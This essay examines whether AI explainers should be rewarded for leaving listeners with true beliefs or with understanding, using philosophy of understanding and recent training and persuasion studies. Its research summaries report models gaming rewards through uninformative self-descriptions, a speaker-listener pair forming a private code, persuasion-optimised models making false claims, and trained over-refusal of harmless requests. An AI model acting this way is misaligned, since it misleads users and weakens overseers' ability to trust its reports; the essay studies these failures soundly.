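# Understanding or True Belief as the Goal of AI Explanation

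## What an explanation can leave in its listener

People ask AI systems to explain why a car overheated, why a court ruled as it did, or how vaccines work. Companies train these systems to give some answers rather than others, so they need a way to measure how good an answer is. They could measure whether the person who asked ends up with a true belief, or whether that person ends up understanding the matter. Teachers treat these as different outcomes, but it isn't obvious that a machine trained to produce understanding would behave any differently from one trained to produce true belief. Part of the difficulty is that philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Some think it is a grasp of what depends on what, others think it is a set of reasoning abilities or a compact model of the matter, and some think it is just more knowledge.

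The explainer is the AI system that gives an explanation, and the listener is the person who receives it. The listener may also be a simulated person, because training needs far more conversations than volunteers could take part in.

### Believing, knowing and understanding

A true belief is the least an explanation can leave its listener with. Someone who correctly guesses that it is raining has one. Knowledge requires more. On the traditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses as its point of comparison, a person knows something when she believes it, it is true, and her belief is justified. Most philosophers would add that she must not be right by sheer luck. Knowledge is also factive, meaning that nobody can know something false. It can still be quite easy to acquire. Someone who glances out of the window can know that it is raining but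 may have no idea why it is raining or when it will stop.

Some knowledge is knowledge of why something is so. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, gives the example of a man who knows that his eyes are watering because he is chopping onions. Aristotle held that understanding why something is so is the same as knowing why it is so, and many recent philosophers still treat understanding as a kind of knowledge.

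The best-known case against equating true belief with understanding is a house fire described by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (*Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, 2009). *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* (Grimm, 2012) retells it. A family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and believes him when he says it was faulty wiring. The boy's belief is true and comes from a reliable source, so he seems to know why the house burned down. But he has, in Pritchard's words, "no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire", and Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why it burned down. The boy could only guess, for example, whether the fire could have started with the electricity switched off.

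Grimm questions this example because a child who knows so little about wiring may not follow the chief's sentence well enough to believe it. The child would then lack the knowledge as well as the understanding. This is a fair worry about a small child, but it is less convincing for older listeners. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher's observation that a student can do well on the rote part of a test about Newton's second law without being able to apply the law to particular cases. Such a student surely believes, on good authority, that force equals mass times acceleration.

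The boy's mother may hear the same words and understand. She already knows that bad wiring can get hot and set things alight, so the chief only has to tell her that it started this fire. Some understanding is this easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an example from the philosophers Carter and Gordon about a tumble dryer that won't run because it isn't plugged in; whoever learns this understands the failure at once. The mother and her son differ in what they brought to the conversation, which nobody could discover by studying the chief's sentence. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) make the same point more generally in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*. An explanation can be a relation between just a theory and the phenomenon it explains, but understanding always involves the person who understands as well. A score for understanding that is used to train an explainer therefore has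 to depend somehow on the listener, not only on the text of the explanation.

Besides single facts, such as why one house burned down, people can understand whole subjects and systems, such as the American Civil War or how engines work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* follows the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig in calling this objectual understanding. Grimm suggests thinking of what a person understands in such cases as a structure whose parts depend on one another. In a dependence relation, one thing is as it is because of another, and causation is the main kind. Philosophers often say that a person who understands "grasps" such connections, which takes more than agreeing that they exist. What grasping consists in is much disputed, but car mechanics who understand engines are an example. They can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and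 anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. A student who has memorised facts from a textbook may be unable to do either.

Objectual understanding also comes in degrees. One mechanic can understand engines better than another, and an expert can have a few false beliefs about minor details and still understand her subject.

### How understanding came back into philosophy

The word "epistemology" comes from the Greek *episteme*, which is usually translated as "knowledge". Several scholars now think "understanding" is closer, because the *episteme* that Plato and Aristotle prized was a systematic grasp of things and their causes. Later philosophers turned to single propositions, such as "I have two hands" or "Jones owns a Ford", perhaps because sceptics had cast doubt on even these.

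In the philosophy of science, the neglect was more deliberate, and the central figure was Carl Hempel. He held that to explain an event is to derive it from a general law and the circumstances. For example, a metal bar rusted because it was iron, the air was damp, and iron rusts in damp air. Whether the conclusion follows doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. People then mostly thought of understanding as a feeling of familiarity, which Hempel did not trust. A good explanation may not produce that feeling, and a poor one can produce it strongly (the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions conspiracy theorists).

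*Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu, 2021) cites a series of passages in which Hempel wrote that explanation aims at understanding, so the many accounts that make him an opponent of understanding as such go too far. By understanding, Hempel meant the insight that an event is an instance of a general pattern. He rejected the sense of familiarity, which in his phrase "breeds content, but no insight". Other philosophers denied that understanding was subjective. Michael Scriven argued in 1962 that it is no more subjective than knowing, since examinations test for both. Michael Friedman pointed out in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological side, because it involves belief, and that hardly anyone thinks it merely subjective for that reason.

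J. D. Trout, writing from 2002 on, stressed how often people have felt sure they saw a connection where there was none. One of Grimm's examples is the supposed link between black bile and melancholy. Henk de Regt replied to Trout in *Making sense of understanding* (2004), and in this and later work he distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, since a person can have either without the other. Trout protested in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that he had already distinguished genuine understanding from the counterfeit kind, so their views may have been closer than the exchange suggested. The distinction lasted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia credits it with helping to open the way for two decades of new work. It also matters for training, because a reward based on whether listeners feel enlightened would reward that feeling whether or not they understood.

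Epistemologists returned to understanding after decades of ever more elaborate definitions of knowledge, when some began to ask which of the states they were defining was worth having. Catherine Elgin argued that many of the greatest achievements of science and art make little sense as a search for knowledge and much more as a search for understanding. Linda Zagzebski thought it one-sided to study intellectual excellences and care only about knowledge. In *Recovering Understanding* (2001), she proposed that people who understand something comprehend a structure in the world, such as an automobile, a piece of music or someone's character, and that they often represent it with pictures or diagrams instead of sentences. Kvanvig (2003) argued that understanding, unlike knowledge, is worth more than any of its parts.

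None of this settles whether understanding is a state of its own, though ordinary speech gives some support to the idea. Hannon cites the philosopher Alison Hills's finding that French, German, Russian, Hebrew and several other languages distinguish knowing why from understanding why, much as English does. He calls this evidence only suggestive, which seems right, since a language can have two words for different amounts of the same thing.

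### Training on a reward

A language model is a program containing a very large number of adjustable values that determine what text it produces. To train it with rewards, developers have it produce many answers, then give each answer, or each whole conversation, a number called the reward. They adjust the values to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and repeat the process many thousands of times. The training target is the outcome that the reward is meant to measure. If the target is true belief about the fire, for instance, the reward might be 1 if the listener afterwards names the right cause and 0 otherwise.

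Training adjusts the explainer to raise its reward score, whatever the developers had in mind when they chose that score. They may have hoped for listeners who understand electrical fires. But if a listener can get full marks by repeating the words "faulty wiring", the explainer can get the full reward by supplying only those two words.

Two training targets differ in practice if training could produce two explainers that tie on one target but not on the other. In the boy's case, one explainer tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. Another tells him the same and adds that a loose connection heats up when current runs through it, and can get hot enough to set fire to whatever is touching it. The two explainers tie if the target is that he can name the cause, but the second should score higher if the target is that he can say whether the fire could have started with the electricity switched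 off. These targets therefore differ in practice, provided that training could produce both explainers.

The definition concerns only scores, so it does not guarantee that training on the two targets would produce different results. The longer explanation also earns full marks for naming the cause, so a model trained only on that target might happen to produce it. But the reward would be no higher than for the two-word answer, and a small penalty for length would push the model towards the shorter one. A difference in scores also does not prove that the more demanding test has detected understanding, since the boy could have learned "no electricity, no fire" by heart.

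The condition about what training could find also matters, because we can easily describe explainers that no training process would ever reach. Suppose the only workable way to get listeners to answer a very long list of factual questions correctly were to teach them the subject properly. Rewarding true beliefs on that list would then select the same explainers as rewarding understanding, even if the two states are distinct.

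### The overheating engine

House fires are awkward to score, because so many things can start one. An invented engine is easier. It overheats exactly when the load is high and either the thermostat is stuck shut or the pump is broken (or both). Whether the radio is on makes no difference. Written as a rule:

overheats = high load AND (stuck thermostat OR broken pump)

With four yes-or-no facts, counting the radio, there are sixteen possible situations, and the engine overheats in six of them.

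Today the load is high, the thermostat is stuck and the pump works, so the engine overheats. Two people who know nothing about engines want to know why. The first is told only that it overheated because the thermostat is stuck. The second learns the rule for when the engine overheats and sees today's facts. She works out that the stuck thermostat made the difference, since with the pump and thermostat both working, the engine would have stayed cool even under a high load.

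The second listener still hasn't been told that a thermostat stuck shut keeps the coolant from reaching the radiator, or that the coolant barely moves without a pump. A strict reader of the house fire case could object that she, like the boy, has no conception of how the cause brings about its effect. But she does know what the overheating depends on, while the first listener knows only what caused it on one day. If a mechanic frees the thermostat tonight and the pump breaks tomorrow, she, unlike him, can work out what a high load will do.

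But they hold the same true belief about why the engine overheated today, so an examiner who asked only about that would have to give them the same mark.

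## Rewarding true belief

An examiner who wants to reward true belief needs a finer measure than right or wrong, because people can be more or less sure of the same claim. Suppose the listener gives a number between 0 and 1 for her confidence that the stuck thermostat caused the overheating. The examiner knows that it did, so the listener's penalty is the square of 1 minus her number. (For a false claim, it would be the square of the number itself.) If she starts at 0.4, her penalty is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. If the explainer brings her to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.01. The explainer's reward can be this reduction in the penalty, 0.35.

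Statisticians call this penalty the Brier score. The squaring matters when the truth is uncertain. Say the evidence gives a 70% chance that the thermostat is to blame. If p is that chance and c is the listener's confidence, her average penalty will be

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on her confidence, and the term before it is smallest when c equals p. When p is 0.7, a confidence of 0.7 gives her an average penalty of 0.21, and complete certainty gives her 0.30. Without the squaring, the penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, and the explainer would do best to make her certain. A strictly proper scoring rule is one whose average score is best only when confidence equals the real probability.

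In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a reward of this kind, with a logarithm in place of the square. The model wrote a paragraph, a reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the reward rose with the probability assigned to the right answer. This reward for true belief taught the model to express its doubts, in phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". Its readers were right about as often as readers of models tuned for factual accuracy alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy better.

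But the formula depends only on the listener's confidence and whether the claim is true. An explainer could show her that the thermostat stays shut in a pan of hot water. It could also simply announce that the thermostat is stuck, tell her that someone as sharp as she is must have suspected it already, or repeat the same sentence five times. If each of these raises her confidence from 0.4 to 0.9, each earns the same reward of 0.35.

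*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people found statements more believable after hearing them repeatedly, even when they knew the subject well. A photograph that proves nothing can have a similar effect. People who used AI systems that made confident statements instead of asking questions reported going along because the system sounded knowledgeable.

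Training on the score would favour whatever moves listeners furthest towards the truth, so it would not necessarily produce a flatterer. If evidence works best, training would favour evidence.

### A speaker trained on its listener's guesses

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, trained an explainer on what its listener came to believe, though in a narrow setting. An image classifier, which they left unchanged, assigns a photograph of a bird to one of 200 species. A second model, the explainer, receives the classifier's internal description of the photograph and picks six claims from a list of 312, such as that the bird has a black wing. A third model, the listener, sees only those claims and guesses which species the classifier chose.

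For each photograph the speaker produced four candidate explanations, which the training procedure ranked by

fidelity + α × (the listener's probability for the classifier's answer)

Fidelity is roughly the share of the claims that are correct for the bird, though a correct claim that the bird lacks some feature counts for less. If α is zero, the speaker's explanations only have to be true. Teneggi and colleagues trained one speaker with α at zero and another with α at 0.2. After each round of training the speaker to prefer its higher-ranked explanations, they retrained the listener on the speaker's new explanations.

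The merely truthful speaker's listener correctly guessed the classifier's answer for 13% of the birds, while the other speaker's listener did so for 53%. The figure rose from 34% to 67% on photographs from 300 everyday categories, and from 85% to 99% on chest X-rays, which had only two possible answers.

A listener's label counted as correct here if it matched the classifier's output. The classifier identified the right species only 76% of the time, so listeners received full credit for reproducing its mistakes.

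Because the speaker and listener train together, they can also develop something like a private code. The speaker could list nearly the same six claims for every goldfinch, whatever the bird in the photograph looked like, and the listener would learn that this list means "goldfinch". Teneggi and colleagues found that the speaker's claims varied less within a species than the birds' real features do, and they suggest such a code as the explanation.

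They therefore tried the explanations on 40 people, who first studied pictures of five species and then had to identify birds from the claims alone. People did better overall with the listener-trained speakers than with the merely truthful one. But they identified the American goldfinch only 52% of the time, while the listener model always identified it. The speaker had mentioned the yellow belly and black eye but not the black wings and forehead, which distinguish the goldfinch from the Wilson's warbler, another yellow bird in the test. Another version of the speaker, trained for a listener who prefers claims about heads, colours and patterns, included both features, and people were right 79% of the time. The merely truthful speaker's claims about the goldfinch were all correct, but none mentioned yellow. With those claims, people were right only 6% of the time, which is worse than guessing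 among five birds.

A reward for the listener's belief produced more useful explanations than a reward for truthfulness alone. The result also shows how much a simulated listener's score can differ from a person's.

### What moves people

The best evidence on what changes people's minds comes from arguments about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence that addressed their own reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that people held such beliefs to meet psychological needs, and that evidence therefore could not change them.

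Since the AI in these dialogues was also polite, fluent and tireless, the evidence might have had little to do with it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. They ran two experiments with 2,193 people in all, and the first gave these results:

| Change to the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
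| None | 10.9 |
| The AI had to inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| The instructions presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the AI turned to stories and appeals to feeling, which did much less. The amount of rapport it built had no measurable link with belief change once the analysis controlled for its other strategies. This is fairly good news for the squared-error score, because an explainer trained to talk people out of false theories would apparently learn to give evidence. But the experiment could not detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so rapport may still add something. In the second experiment, one message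 written for the particular believer had about 79% of the effect of a whole dialogue.

Sometimes there are few facts to give. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, repeated the exercise within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Dialogues lowered belief in participants' theories by about seven points more than an unrelated chat, and by about six more than a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on facts than it does with older theories and more often urged caution or pointed people to credible sources. That may well have been the right lesson, and a proper scoring rule would reward it in the long run, but an examiner couldn't have written a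 reliable answer key that week.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with an AI told to argue either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them. They seem to have been persuaded by material that looked like evidence, which they had little means of checking during the conversation.

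A squared-error score wouldn't reward an explainer for spreading these theories, because raising confidence in a false claim raises the penalty. But if the score measured only that one belief, it would reward an explainer for using falsehoods to talk someone out of a false theory. When the unguarded model argued *against* the theories, a fact-checking model rated 11.8% of its relevant factual claims as false.

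When the examiner knows that a single claim is true, rewarding belief in it is the same as rewarding persuasion. A large study of political persuasion is therefore relevant, although most of its topics were matters of opinion with no correct answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

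They also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made openly available models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive but lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points. The same pattern appeared when models were told to concentrate on facts and evidence. This instruction made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, but 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that, under the most persuasive combination of conditions, a model would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

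In the study, persuasion rose with the number of claims a model made, and the errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the study doesn't support the conclusion that lying itself persuades. An explainer rewarded for producing one true belief might likewise have no incentive to lie, but also no incentive to be careful about its other claims.

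### Scoring many claims at once

A defender of true belief can reply that the mistake is scoring one claim at a time. An explanation leaves its listener with many beliefs, and the examiner can score all of them.

Suppose the explainer tells the engine's owner that the thermostat is stuck and, to convince her, invents a recall notice from the manufacturer. Her confidence that the thermostat is stuck rises from 0.4 to 0.9, which earns the explainer 0.35, as before. But her confidence that there was a recall rises from 0.1 to 0.8, which increases the penalty for that false belief from 0.01 to 0.64. The explainer's net loss is 0.28. If it had left out the recall and raised her confidence about the thermostat only to, say, 0.6, it would have gained 0.20.

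Rewarding true belief looks workable. The examiner could take the list of claims from the conversation itself, so that the explainer is judged on what it chose to say. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Asking listeners how strongly they believe every claim would be slow, but the examiner could ask about a few chosen at random. The explainer shouldn't know in advance which ones.

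The list needs conclusions as well as supporting claims. In one experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against them, and hardly changed its ability to debunk them. But when told to promote them, it still raised belief by 4.6 points. It could pick suggestive facts, leave out their context and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. If the list contained only those facts, the explainer would earn a reward for misleading people. Adding "the moon landing was faked" to the list would turn that reward into a loss, if the conclusion has enough weight in the total.

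The list can also include claims of the form "p because q". The two people who learned why the engine overheated score equally on the claim that the stuck thermostat caused it. They can score differently on the claim that the stuck thermostat mattered today only because the load was high. The first person has heard nothing about load, and if he answers 0.5, his penalty is 0.25. The second knows the rule, so she can be nearly certain. She can also reject the claim that the engine overheated because the radio was on, while he may only be able to guess.

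For an explainer that had to prepare people for such a list, saying "the thermostat is stuck" would no longer be enough. Because it would have only a few sentences and wouldn't know which "because" claims would come up, it would do better to teach the rule than to give each answer separately. So rewarding true belief, over a suitable list, may already require a good deal of explanation. Whether enough beliefs of this kind add up to understanding is a separate question, but the two targets are much closer than they first appeared.

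The longer list deals quite well with invention and misleading selection, if it includes the relevant claims. It can also expose some flattery, if the listener comes away with false beliefs about herself and the examiner thinks to ask about them, but it leaves other problems unsolved.

"Because" claims are harder to mark than plain facts. If the thermostat and the pump are both broken and the load is high, did the engine overheat because of the thermostat? It would have overheated even with a working thermostat, since the broken pump would have been enough. Reasonable people give different answers, and the examiner has to choose one before training begins.

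More seriously, a listener can accept a true "because" claim on the explainer's word, just as the boy accepted the fire chief's. Under any list of this kind, an explainer that firmly asserts and repeats twenty true claims scores as well as one that gives good reasons for them, if the listener ends up equally sure of each.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied how explanations affect people's decisions when the AI is sometimes wrong. Their 320 participants each judged 20 cases, predicting either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change how often people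 were right. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. In a follow-up analysis, much of the increase with explanations came from cases where the AI was wrong.

Under a squared-error score, then, these explanations would probably have done little better than the bare predictions. This isn't a defect in the score. If the examiner marks against the true answers and includes cases where the explainer is mistaken, training will favour explanations that help people notice the mistakes, if it can find any. Marusich and colleagues did not train their explanations for this, so better ones may exist. The bird experiment could not have identified them, because it defined the classifier's answer as the right one.

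Listeners may also come to believe the truth about the claims they discuss without getting better at judging new ones. Over a month, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, and discuss them with an AI that argued for the correct answer. Their accuracy on the headlines they discussed rose by 21% on average. Straight after these conversations, they judged new headlines alone, and their accuracy on these was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. This is weak evidence that the AI made anyone worse, because the study had so few people and used only four new headlines at a time. Their unaided accuracy before each session's conversation also showed no significant change. But there was no sign that they had learned to spot fakes, even though the AI would have been rated a success if it had been scored on the headlines they discussed.

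The examiner could add questions about next month's headlines to the list. The explainer couldn't supply those answers in advance, so the listener would have to work them out without its help.

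## Grasping what depends on what

An examiner can also find new questions by asking what would happen if some part of the situation changed, such as whether the engine would still overheat with a lighter load or with the radio off. The philosopher James Woodward made these what-if questions central to his theory of causal explanation (*Making Things Happen*, 2003), and other philosophers have since used them to explain what understanding is. On their view, a person understands something when she grasps what it depends on, and she shows this by answering what-if questions.

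### Two ways to know a cause

Grimm defends the old idea that understanding is knowledge of causes, but he thinks people can know a cause in two ways. In arithmetic, someone who reads 207 + 86 = 293 off a calculator knows that it is true, and may even accept on good authority that it is necessarily true, without seeing for herself that the sum couldn't come to anything else. Likewise, a person can accept the fire chief's word that faulty wiring caused a fire, or she can see for herself how the fire depended on the wiring, so that with sound wiring the house would still be standing. Grimm thinks only someone who sees this dependence understands. Knowing the separate facts is not enough either. A father may know that his son has hives and can't breathe easily, and that the boy has just eaten peanuts, without connecting the two.

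On this view, the boy in the house fire case understands more than Pritchard allowed. If he sees that sound wiring would have prevented the fire, he understands a little, and the fire chief understands more. Grimm makes the same point about onions. A cook knows that her eyes would stop watering if she stopped chopping. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can also predict the effect of another vegetable that contains them. Grimm argues that if the cook had to know the chemistry to understand, we could also require the chemist to know the physics behind it, and most of what we ordinarily call understanding would no longer count. So the woman who learned the engine's rule understands why it overheated, though a mechanic understands it better.

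Not every causal influence matters, however. A car radio draws current, which makes the engine work a little harder, so switching it on probably warms the engine very slightly. But it makes no difference to whether the engine overheats. Michael Strevens, whom Grimm cites, bases explanation on this kind of difference-making and distinguishes it from the underlying causal influence.

Mathematics is a harder case. Mărăşoiu argues in *Mathematical understanding and "What if things had been different?" questions* that it provides counterexamples to Grimm's account. One difficulty may be that nobody can say what would happen if 7 were not prime. An examiner could instead ask whether a theorem still holds without one of its assumptions, but this is a different kind of question.

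### Accuracy and comprehensiveness

Finnur Dellsén's account comes closest to a score for understanding. In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén says that a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better she understands. Someone who thinks the radio makes the engine overheat has an inaccurate model, and someone who has never heard of the pump has an incomplete one. It can be worth giving up some accuracy to cover more, or some coverage to be more accurate. How good the model must be and which connections it must include depend on the context. For example, physicians and ecologists need to know different things to understand human mating.

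On Dellsén's account, knowing what does *not* depend on what also contributes to understanding. Galileo showed that the acceleration of a falling object does not depend on its mass. This doesn't explain why objects fall, but people who know it understand gravity better. Dellsén uses cases like this against Strevens's "simple view", on which understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. Some facts may have no explanation, perhaps including the strength of the electromagnetic force, which physicists express as a number close to 1/137. If so, a physicist who discovered that nothing determines this number would understand electromagnetism better than a colleague who was still looking for its cause. A defender of the simple view can deny this, but that seems less natural to me. If an examiner accepts Dellsén's view, questions about the radio belong in the test, and an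 explainer can earn marks by saying that the radio is irrelevant.

Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that this account doesn't separate a scientist's understanding from a layperson's. Their main example is a standard model of predators and prey, here lynxes (y) and hares (x):

rate of change in hares = αx − βxy

rate of change in lynxes = δxy − γy

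The four Greek letters stand for how fast hares breed, how fast lynxes eat them, how much the lynx population grows for each hare eaten, and how fast lynxes die. Someone could have a fully accurate and comprehensive model of which of these things depend on which others and still be unable to work out from it that the two populations rise and fall in cycles, with the lynxes following the hares.

Linnemann and Michels would therefore also consider how close a person's model is to the established scientific ones, and whether she knows where those models stop working. A physicist who treats a basketball as a point without spin knows that this model is good enough for estimating the angle of a shot but useless for advice about spin.

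Dellsén could reply that *how* one thing depends on another is part of the dependence, so the crude model was incomplete. Whether or not that reply works, an examiner can deal with the first complaint by asking better questions. Both the scientist and the layperson can say whether lynx numbers depend on hare numbers, but only the scientist can say what will happen to the lynxes over the next five years if the hares double this spring. To test whether someone knows a model's limits, the examiner also has to ask questions to which the right answer is that the model doesn't apply. An explainer for car owners may not have to teach those limits.

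### Sixteen engines

The invented engine overheats when the load is high and either the thermostat is stuck or the pump is broken. The examiner can ask about all sixteen of the engine's situations.

| What the listener goes by | Right when it overheats (6) | Right when it stays cool (10) | Total (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no overheating" | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The thermostat alone | 4 | 6 | 10 |
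| The load alone | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| The full rule | 6 | 10 | 16 |

An explainer that says only "the thermostat is stuck" can leave its listener with the second row of this table. Another explainer names the same cause and teaches the rule, which leads to the last row. The two tie if the target is a true belief about why the engine overheated today, and they score 10 and 16 if the target is a grasp of what the overheating depends on. Training could easily find both explanations, since each takes only a sentence or two. The targets therefore differ in practice. (A listener could also reach 16 by memorising sixteen answers, which is a separate problem.)

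The thermostat listener has learned something true and relevant but, oddly, does no better than someone who always says no, because the engine stays cool in most of the situations. A common remedy is to find the share of right answers separately for the situations where the engine stays cool and those where it doesn't, multiply the two shares, and take the square root. The person who always says no then scores 0, the thermostat listener 0.63, and the listener with the rule 1.

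The load listener also shows why a high score alone is weak evidence of understanding. She gets 14 right without knowing that the thermostat or the pump matters, and a mechanic would check those parts. She gets six of the eight high-load situations right, but only because she says yes every time.

### From questions to a reward

Researchers who study how to explain AI systems arrived at much the same test by a different route. Their test measures simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the system will do on new inputs. Early studies used human volunteers, and later ones often replaced them with language models to save money.

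The score should count only what the explanation adds, because people can often guess a good deal without one. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, therefore have a predictor guess twice. It sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed version. Then it guesses again with the model's explanation in front of it. Their related paper *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses two rounds as well, with both people and language models as predictors. The improvement can be expressed as a share of the improvement that was possible:

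gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the engine, suppose a listener without an explanation always says no and so gets 10 of 16 answers right. Teaching her the rule gives a gain of 1. Telling her that the engine overheats when the load is high and the thermostat is stuck brings her to 14 right answers, a gain of 0.67. Telling her only about the thermostat gives a gain of 0 if she goes by that alone.

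In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models on a test of this kind. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, the researchers added a cue to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the first would answer without the cue. Training reinforced the reasoning if the prediction was right. Otherwise, the first model rewrote its reasoning until the prediction was right, up to ten times.

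This improved the predictions by 35 points on the same square-root score as above. When the new questions were more varied, for instance asking for the least of something instead of the most, accuracy rose by only two points. To pass the cue test, the reasoning mostly has to mention the cue when it mattered and not otherwise. Varied questions require the reasoning to show much more of what the answer depends on.

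### A model that describes itself

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, used a similar reward to train a model to describe its own behaviour in general, starting with imaginary coins. They taught a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to write sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. They also trained it to state the bias of half the coins. For the other half they trained it only on sequences, and it was bad at stating those coins' biases.

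The researchers then trained it on 40 of these remaining coins. The model writes a sequence of flips for one coin. Separately, without that sequence in view, it makes ten attempts to state the coin's chance of heads. If the sequence has h heads and t tails, a stated chance of p scores

(h log p + t log(1 − p)) / (h + t)

Suppose 70 of 100 coin flips are heads. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, stating a 0.7 probability of heads scores an average of −0.61 per flip, compared with −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.9. Training makes higher-scoring statements more likely. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is strictly proper.

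This training left out ten coins. For those ten, the match between the bias the model stated and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving the average bias for every coin. A model that had directly learned the true biases of the other 90 coins did about as well, at 0.62.

Rules in plain English are harder to score. Pres and colleagues asked the model to describe in two or three sentences how it handles a type of request, such as requests involving discrimination. In a separate conversation, the model responded to a real request of that type. Eight copies of the same model then judged whether the response followed the rule, and their average verdict was the reward. The judges had different instructions, such as to favour or reject a utilitarian reading. Vague rules like "be safe" were expected to divide them, unlike precise ones. At each step the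 model produced eight versions of its rule, and training favoured those that scored above the rest.

These judges checked whether each response complied with the rule instead of predicting how likely it was under the rule. Pres and colleagues had first asked for those predictions, but the estimates varied too little to be useful for training. They consider the reliance on compliance checks the method's biggest limitation.

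Gemini 2.5 Flash, another company's model, then tested the model's rules by using them to predict whether it would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Before training, the rules made the predictions slightly worse, with a gain of −0.09. After training, the gain was 0.81. In a second test, Gemini wrote new requests that the model should refuse under its own rule. The model refused 36% of such requests before training and 92% afterwards. This is strong evidence that rewarding consistency can teach a model to describe itself more accurately, at least in a narrow area.

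But some of the rules scored well even though they were uninformative. One user asked for a company policy that would give an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. The trained model's rule for requests about AI and human control was that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or describe methods of suicide. The model wrote the policy, and the judges gave full marks because the policy did neither. The rule was true, but it didn't mention anything about a request on human control that might affect how the model responds.

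Pres and colleagues also trained in the opposite direction, by rewarding behaviour that fitted the model's stated rules. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%. But the rules became less useful for prediction, with a gain of −0.29, partly because the model had become easier to predict without them. Gemini's accuracy at predicting it without seeing a rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. The model also refused about 10% of harmless requests, at least three times as many as before.

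A model that refused every request, and said so, would be perfectly predictable. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues added a separate reward that discourages needless refusals. They acknowledge that their method may also discourage good strategies that are hard to put into words. When a reward depends on how well people can predict a system, and training can change both the system and its explanation, simpler behaviour is always one way to earn the reward.

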